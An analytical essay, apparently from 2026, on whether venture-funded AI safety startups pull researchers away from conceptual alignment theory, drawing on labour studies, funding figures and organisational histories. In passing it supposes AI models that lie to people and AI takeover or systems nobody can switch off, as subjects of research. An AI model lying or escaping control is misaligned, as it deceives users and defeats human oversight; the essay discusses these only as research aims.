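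Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, compared AI researchers who left for industry with similar ones who stayed. Miserocchi and colleagues reported that leavers' work received more citations only temporarily. Comparing leavers with stayers is weaker than comparing two groups of movers, because the stayers may have been people who would have refused any company's offer. In 2025, Jurowetzki and co-authors reported in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* that research tended to become less novel and less influential after the move. This seems to conflict with the increase in highly cited AI papers at the six big firms, though the studies used different data and measures.

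### How employers choose among researchers

Miserocchi and colleagues also isolated one part of how employers select people. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Many papers are borderline, and their acceptance is partly luck.

The economists studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020. They weighted the rejected authors to resemble the accepted ones in reviewers' scores, background and career so far. Among people not already at one of the six firms, acceptance raised the chance of working at one by about 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. For students and postdocs, the increase reached 9.4 points by the third year.

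Having a paper accepted is unlikely to make someone more interested in money, so the increase probably came from employers noticing the paper. Among students and postdocs, the lasting increase was mostly among men. Women with an accepted paper became more likely to get a tenure-track post instead.

Conceptual alignment researchers who mainly post essays online don't send employers this signal, so recruiters may be less likely to draw them away.

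### Where startups fit in

None of these estimates isolates AI researchers who left for startups. Miserocchi and colleagues studied moves to six giant firms, while Akcigit and colleagues grouped all destinations outside academia together when estimating research output.

Akcigit and colleagues report that after 2017, the share of young AI academics leaving each year for large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share leaving for all other employers stayed at 2.6%. Those other employers include startups and big young companies, so startups were probably not the main reason more academics were leaving. But the data end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and the rush of investment that followed.

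A small company may have less money than a large one for work unrelated to its product, but it may also give early employees more say over what they study. The biomedical firms are closer to startups in size, though their scientists had academic careers to return to.

### The students professors leave behind

A professor's departure can also affect students at the university. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, examined AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018. Students at those universities later founded fewer AI startups and raised less money. The effect was clear when the departing professors had tenure, worked at top universities or specialised in deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI models.

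Since the students didn't decide whether their professors left, the professors' taste for commercial work can't easily explain the result. A shared cause still could if, for example, a university in financial trouble lost its professors and also gave its students less help with their companies. Gofman and Jin report further evidence against such explanations and think the most likely cause is that students learned less about AI.

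Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain* reports that, in the first draft, the effect was largest for doctoral students and for students who enrolled after the professor had left. This fits the idea that students missed out on knowledge. But ambitious students may also avoid a university that has just lost its best-known AI professor, in which case part of the effect would come from a change in who enrolled.

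The study measures startups, so it can't show whether students' research topics changed. It does suggest that counting only the people who leave underestimates the loss to the field. If a theorist who trains two newcomers a year joins a company for five years, it could lose ten trained people as well as the theorist's own work.

### What carries over to alignment theory

Life scientists who patent usually keep their university salary, laboratory and students, and add commercial work to their job. Most alignment theorists have no university post, so someone who leaves a grant-funded position for a startup is more like the biomedical scientists who left permanently, or the AI researchers whose publication counts fell by more than half.

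Before ChatGPT, many leading AI labs let established academics they hired keep university posts at least part-time, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Professors disagree about whether this has become rarer. Akcigit and colleagues found that second jobs provided a growing share of AI academics' income from about 2017. A safety startup could similarly give a theorist time for their own research, such as two days a week, but it would have to pay for that time itself.

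Commercial work also overlaps less with alignment theory than with biology. A biochemist may be able to use the same experiments to publish a finding about how a protein works and to patent a drug based on it. Contact with companies can also bring new questions, equipment and money, which may be why scientists who patented published more. Working on a company's testing software usually doesn't help a theorist with a proof about deception, although working with real models might suggest better questions.

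Researchers are also harder to replace in a small field. The 26% estimate assumes that a university can quickly hire another competent biologist. In a field with only a dozen or so people in dedicated groups, there may be nobody ready to take over a particular line of work.

The evidence on which scientists take up commercial work probably applies better to AI safety. Scientists who patented or left for companies already differed from their colleagues, so a theorist who joins a startup may well have been moving towards practical work anyway. Attributing the whole drop in their theoretical work to the startup would exaggerate its effect. Life scientists with the least patentable research were also less likely to patent, so startups may be least likely to attract the theorists whose work is furthest from any product.

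## Whether startups draw people away from conceptual alignment research

Startups have probably drawn few people away from conceptual alignment research so far. They mostly hire people to run experiments, and the clearest moves away from theory happened at organisations without investors. Donors and governments also committed large sums to theory in 2026. Startups could still damage the field by recruiting senior theorists, who are few and hard to replace.

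Nobody appears to have followed a group of theorists and counted how many left for companies. The evidence comes from grant announcements, the histories of a few organisations and public arguments between people who know them.

### What the theorists work on

In agent foundations, Abram Demski studies when a reasoner should trust a version of itself that it has changed. According to *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski's first paper assumed that the effects of such a change were known and certain. The next paper allowed for some chance that any action would disrupt the reasoner's thinking.

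The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on heuristic arguments, which predict what an AI model will do by analysing its workings instead of running it. Researchers can test a leading model on random mathematics problems to measure the share it solves, but they can't yet work out that share from the model's internal calculations. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, argues in *Returning to ARC* that this lack of understanding is at the root of the alignment problem. Without knowing why a model works, researchers can't tell which new situations would make it fail.

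Other theorists study how models learn. Timaeus, the nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment, merged in 2026 into a larger nonprofit called Resolution. (Resolution launched as Sequent, but it is a different organisation from the London startup.) Resolution also studies debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find mistakes. According to Resolution's *Sequent scale and automation*, the aim is to prove that, under stated assumptions, enough training time and data would make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare. The assumptions may not strictly hold for real models, so Resolution plans experiments to bring real training closer to them.

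RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, borrows its approach from cryptography, where researchers learned to define security precisely before building systems that achieve it. Its founders include Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start the institute.

### Who pays for theory in 2026

The largest known grant is Coefficient Giving's $160 million to Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of that is fixed, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, gave Timaeus about $1.6 million in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*. Resolution's grant is about 100 times as large, though much of it will pay for experiments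 and computing.

Governments also pay for theory. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund supported by governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 chosen. One winning team, led by economists at Yale and MIT, studies which rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR (2026) describes a similar project by Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto, who uses game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents.

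Halcyon and the Safe AI Fund both belong to the coalition behind the Alignment Project. The five conceptual theorists could therefore apply for a grant from a programme that the Safe AI Fund supports, even though the fund wouldn't invest in them.

The table below also includes figures from Hemmadi's *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026), *Mathematics for Safe AI* from the British public research funder ARIA, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. The amounts cover different periods, and most include some experimental work, so adding them up would overstate how much goes to conceptual research.

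| Source of money | Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Resolution | Up to $160 million | Theory and experiments, partly automated |
| Coefficient Giving | Mathematical AI Safety Institute | $10 million to start | Research semesters for up to 30 mathematics professors |
| Governments, companies and charities | Alignment Project | £27 million | 60 projects so far, in fields from economics to learning theory |
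| ARIA | 15 small projects | Up to £500,000 each | Mathematical ways to verify, understand and control AI |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners | Winners of a 2026 call | $10 million | Safety when AI agents with different owners interact |

The Cooperative AI Foundation expects market forces to solve some problems with such agents and wants its grants to cover the others. ARIA funds a project to define precisely what it would take to make an AI system reveal what it knows. Another ARIA project involves Jason Gross of the startup Theorem, so public money for mathematical safety research sometimes goes to companies too.

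People who work alone have less secure funding. Demski had grants and donations for 2025 and 2026 but was seeking funding for 2027 on Manifund. A fund that began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to people in this position. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, the fund is going through a transition and may pay late.

### A simple model of displacement

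Displacement is the loss to one kind of work when somebody who would have done it takes a different job. Suppose startups hire *S* technical people, and a share *c* of them would otherwise have done conceptual research. Conceptual research then loses *cS* people. If the startups' founders and employees later get rich and donate enough to pay for *r* new research posts, the net loss is

*L* = *cS* − *r*

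Smaller companies employed about 75 technical safety staff in 2025. If that number rose to 300, startups would take six people from conceptual research if *c* were 2%, and 30 if it were 10%. Dedicated theory groups had about a dozen people in 2025, so even six people would be equal to about half their staff.

The true share is probably nearer 2%. Theorists in dedicated groups made up about 2% of technical safety staff in 2025, so *c* would be about 2% if startups recruited equally from every part of the field. The actual share is probably lower, since startups advertise for people who can test ideas on real models. For *c* to reach 10%, startups would have to seek out theorists, as companies that sell mathematical proofs might.

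If each post costs $200,000 a year, as assumed earlier for the five theorists, replacing six would cost $1.2 million a year and replacing 30 would cost $6 million. But few donors give only to theory. If people who made money from startups gave 2% of their donations to conceptual research, they would have to donate $60 million a year in total to replace the six posts, or $300 million to replace the 30.

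The donations would also arrive late. Suppose startups hire the six theorists now and the startups' founders can't sell shares for seven years. Conceptual research loses 42 person-years of work. If the founders then pay for 12 theorists, six more than there would have been without the startups, it will take another seven years to make up the loss. Resolution's founders think superintelligent AI may arrive within a few years, in which case the later work might come too late to help.

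### Why the loss depends on what is scarce

The formula assumes that nobody replaces a theorist who leaves, which is true only if there are too few theorists. If there are too few jobs instead, someone else fills the vacancy, and the loss is close to zero.

The table below shows what happens when startups hire 30 theorists in a field with 60 funded posts.

| Qualified theorists at first | Posts filled at first | Theorists who remain | Posts filled afterwards | Loss |
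|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| 70 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

Donations can make up for lost theorists only when there are spare theorists to hire. Startup wealth might, for example, pay for ten extra posts. If the field started with 100 theorists, the 70 who remain would fill all 70 posts, ten more than were filled before. In the other two cases the new posts would stay empty, because there aren't enough people even for the old ones. The formula gives a net loss of 20 in all three cases, but the results would be a gain of ten, a loss of 20 and a loss of 30.

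Even when many people apply for a post, the replacement may be worse than the researcher who left. If startups hired the 30 best theorists, other applicants would fill their posts, but the research would be weaker.

In 2026 both kinds of scarcity seem to exist. There are too few posts for newcomers. The Alignment Project turned down more than 90% of its applicants, including about 40 that had reached the shortlist. According to Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, many mathematicians want to contribute but lack a clear way in. Some of these people are presumably unsuitable, but if a startup hired one who was suitable, someone else could probably take that person's place in alignment research.

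Experienced theorists are scarcer than the money to employ them. Resolution says the available funding is hard to spend partly because too few experienced researchers could help found organisations. It admits that it may worsen this shortage by recruiting the same people as everyone else. It doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, so it can't easily train the surplus of newcomers to become the senior staff it lacks.

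How much startups draw people away from conceptual research depends partly on whether research groups are hiring, which can change quickly. ARC paused hiring for its theory team in January 2024, so a theorist who joined a startup then might not have had the option of working there. By 2026 Christiano expected ARC to grow rapidly within months, so the same choice would have been a greater loss to conceptual research.

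### Ought, Conjecture, Timaeus and others

Ought's move into Elicit is the clearest case of alignment researchers joining a company. But Ought had already used donors' money to try other directions, including a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Its staff might have kept building tools for reasoning even without investors, in which case the move took very little away from conceptual research.

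Conjecture, a London company, took investors' money and still pursued an unusual research idea. According to Longterm Wiki, whose machine-written articles can contain mistakes, it tried to build AI systems whose reasoning people can follow, instead of aligning existing language models. In 2022 Conjecture also ran Refine, a programme for people with new ideas about alignment. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd would like to see more programmes of that kind. Conjecture may have taken some theorists from other jobs, but it also gave a few newcomers time to think.

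Timaeus drew people towards theory without selling shares. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced it in October 2023 as a remote organisation that would look for breakthroughs in alignment using deep ideas from mathematics. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct its research. Three years later Timaeus joined Resolution. Resolution's money comes from a donor, but its founders' reasons for growing sound commercial. They expected a single large organisation to raise money more easily and to meet the security standards that AI labs may require before they share their best models.

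Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that Resolution was approaching 30 staff after its first couple of months and aims for 40 to 80 within two years. The thread also lists ARC and Simplex, which studies how AI models learn, as other theory groups that are expanding. Some of Resolution's researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, so a well-funded nonprofit can draw people away from a public body much as a startup could.

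Softmax, the company Kidd had doubts about, is harder to place, because it isn't clear whether its staff would otherwise have done conceptual research.

In these cases, the stated reasons for moving are mostly about research plans and access to resources. None of the organisations is known to have lost a group of theorists to an unrelated safety startup. This is weak evidence, because a single theorist can join a startup without any public announcement.

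### Moves away from theory without venture money

Venture capital can't be the only reason theorists leave theory if they also leave it where there are no investors. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, did much of the early work on agent foundations, but since 2024 it has put most of its effort into policy and public communication.

In *The Problem*, MIRI's Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) explain why they think research alone won't be enough. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's technical understanding, but they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this. Someone with that view might give up theory because it looks too slow, even with a guaranteed salary.

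Other theorists disagree. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist. Yudkowsky thought today's institutions could not align superintelligent AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Their views on whether theory can succeed in time seem to have shaped their careers more than any difference in funding did.

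MATS has no shareholders either, but it has also moved towards experiments. In the discussion below his essay, Kidd described "an increasing pivot from more theoretical to empirical AI safety mentors". Oliver Habryka complained that by the end of the programme, half of the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd disagreed and said measures of fellows' technical ability had risen consistently. Another critic claimed MATS had "kicked out" almost all the mentors who worked on real alignment problems.

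Competition could have produced part of this change. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. If ten theorists had applied each time and MATS had accepted them at the same rate as other applicants, it would have taken ten in 2022 and about three in 2026. The rejected theorists might reasonably feel that MATS had pushed them out, even if it had no objection to theory.

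Kidd also said that the share of fellows who were strong Connectors had fallen, while their number had generally risen. For example, a cohort of 30 fellows that is 20% Connectors has six of them, while a cohort of 100 that is 10% Connectors has ten. Habryka might therefore notice that a typical fellow has become less interested in big questions, while Kidd could correctly say that MATS trains more people who are interested in them.

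MATS's 2026 programme seems to contradict the claim that MATS dropped nearly all serious theory. Its theory track covers agent foundations and formal models of trust, and MATS describes the methods as "largely paper, pen, and proof". MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists ARC researchers as mentors. It is unclear how many places these projects have.

This comparison with nonprofits isn't perfect, because investors' money can affect MATS indirectly. Habryka pointed out that the best-funded organisations mainly want machine learning researchers, and that applicants want their well-paid jobs. If a nonprofit judges itself partly by where its fellows find work, it then has a reason to train the people labs and startups hire. MATS now says that it trains "researchers and founders".

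AI labs probably attract theorists more strongly than startups do, since they can pay more and offer access to the best models. Resolution's founders considered joining a lab but decided against it, partly because they think most safety research at labs has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all experimental. They warn that even if a lab promised a theorist freedom, urgent problems with current models could still take up the theorist's time.

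Some researchers have used labs as a step towards theory. Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and took leave from the University of Toronto to work on safety at OpenAI. By September he had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, where professors will spend a semester learning from people who build advanced models. Kalai also moved from OpenAI to RESI. Both are famous enough to raise money for an institute, so less prominent theorists may find it harder to leave a lab and keep doing theory.

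### What customers and donors reward

A theorist who joins a startup might still do theory there if the company's incentives allowed it, but Kat Woods, who advises people on AI safety careers, thinks those incentives usually wouldn't. According to *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, Woods argues that nonprofits distort people's incentives slightly but companies distort them massively. Donors may misjudge what would help the world, but they usually try to help it, whereas customers want to improve their own lives. Woods would start with a nonprofit and turn to investors only if donors wouldn't fund it.

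Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes, who have both worked on BlueDot Impact's Incubator Week, think grants cause a different problem, because a researcher can spend years on a useless project as long as grantmakers and colleagues find it persuasive. A company, they argue, soon learns whether anyone will pay, and it fails publicly if nobody does. Mawby has a stake in the argument because he is building a safety company, but he and Landes accept that businesses won't pay for some valuable research.

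They also argue that secret research at a company is better than no research. They say this assumes that companies bring new people into AI safety instead of moving them from nonprofits. The assumption is reasonable if *c* is close to zero. But if a company hires a theorist who would otherwise have published everything, secret research replaces open research, and the argument fails.

Conceptual research is a hard case for both sides because nobody can directly observe most of its value. Suppose a company has two ways to detect when an AI model is lying. The first catches 95% of lies today but will fail on much more capable models. The second catches 80% and will still work on those models. A bank that tries both will sensibly buy the first, so the company has a financial incentive to favor it over the method that matters more in the long run.

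A donor who cares about the long run would prefer the second method but can't predict the future either. If a persuasive theorist proposes a third method that will never work, the donor might fund that one instead. The donor does have a better goal, as Woods argues, but Mawby and Landes are right that people can have a good goal without knowing whether they are achieving it.

AE Studio, a consulting company that also does alignment research, acknowledges in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* that having customers may lead companies to favour ideas that only work on current technology, and calls this risk "a serious worry". But it expects that researchers could often detect when a method starts to fail, and that repeated improvements might turn some weak ideas into lasting ones. This is a good answer for methods that fail gradually on models people can still control, but not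 if the first clear failure comes from a system that nobody can switch off.

Christiano estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Including its other benefits, ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If a takeover would kill eight billion people, that reduction would save an expected 32 million lives, but no customer or donor could notice a change of 0.4 percentage points.

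Theorists get some feedback too. ARC is betting that explaining what a model does is not much harder than training the model to do it. Christiano puts the chance of this at less than 50% but thinks that if the bet fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Other mathematicians can also find errors in a proof. Such checks can rule out a wrong idea even when they can't show that an idea will make the world safer.

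Donors can use this kind of feedback if they ask experts to help them choose what to fund. The Alignment Project used specialist reviewers and a second board that compared the reviewers' judgements. Investors could hire the same reviewers, but they still wouldn't have a product to sell if a proof were correct.

Incentives can also change a theorist's work without anyone deciding to change it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research warned that each commercial decision is easy to rationalise at the time. A startup's theorist might spend March fixing a problem for an important customer and May preparing a demonstration for investors. Each request would be reasonable, but after a year of them the theorist might have done no theoretical work.

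### Whether wealth from shares comes back as grants

Fortunes made in technology already fund a lot of conceptual research. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Topos Institute's *Supporters* lists Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb among the institute's major donors. Topos, a mathematical research institute, has also received grants from ARIA and American government agencies. Most of these fortunes come from companies unrelated to AI safety, so they add to *r* without the matching loss of theorists.

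Money from safety startups has been much slower to return. After selling its Elicit shares, Ought seems to have given roughly $1 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. The gift was for AI tools that help people reason, not for conceptual research, though the many theorists who publish on LessWrong may benefit indirectly.

Founders may also prefer to fund work that resembles what they know. Founders Pledge, a charity whose members promise to donate part of what they make from their companies, gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research to test whether AI models manipulate people. Founders can understand such tests and see the results. Two grants are too few to show what founders in general would choose.

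The Anthropic co-founders' pledges to give away most of their shares could completely change the amounts. Stan reports that in September 2026 Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares. Berger compared this to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations.

So far these are promises and forecasts. As of early December 2026, no announced grant for conceptual research appears to have come from the Anthropic founders' shares. Resolution hopes to benefit from the Anthropic listing, but Coefficient Giving was its only funder at the start. The founders could also keep their pledges by giving everything to global health or safety experiments.

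AI companies already fund conceptual work. Anthropic and OpenAI both support the Alignment Project, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the project's total funding. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* says the company wants to support "conceptual approaches that can be pursued outside of frontier labs".

Anyone who counts Anthropic's wealth as a benefit of venture funding should also count the people Anthropic has hired. In the model, its donations would add to *r*, and its staff, including any theorists who now work on current AI models, would add to *S*. Nobody has published the figures needed to compare the two effects.

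Donations from newly rich people can also stop suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, which relied on a cryptocurrency exchange for its money, gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months before the exchange collapsed in 2022. A theorist who had turned down a startup because of a promised grant could have lost the grant as well.

If Berger's forecast is right and only 0.1% of the money goes to conceptual research, that would be $40 million a year, enough for 200 posts at $200,000 each and far more than the 30 people startups would take in the worse case. Conceptual research would then be short of people rather than money, and each experienced theorist who joined a startup would be a real loss.

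The remedy would be to bring in more theorists. PIBBSS and the research organisation Iliad offer mathematicians six weeks to plan a project in alignment, then help them apply for money to start new research groups. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute will hold its first full semester in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. If it filled its 30 places twice a year and one professor in ten stayed in the field, it would add six theorists a year. If *c* were 2%, 300 startup jobs would take six theorists in total.
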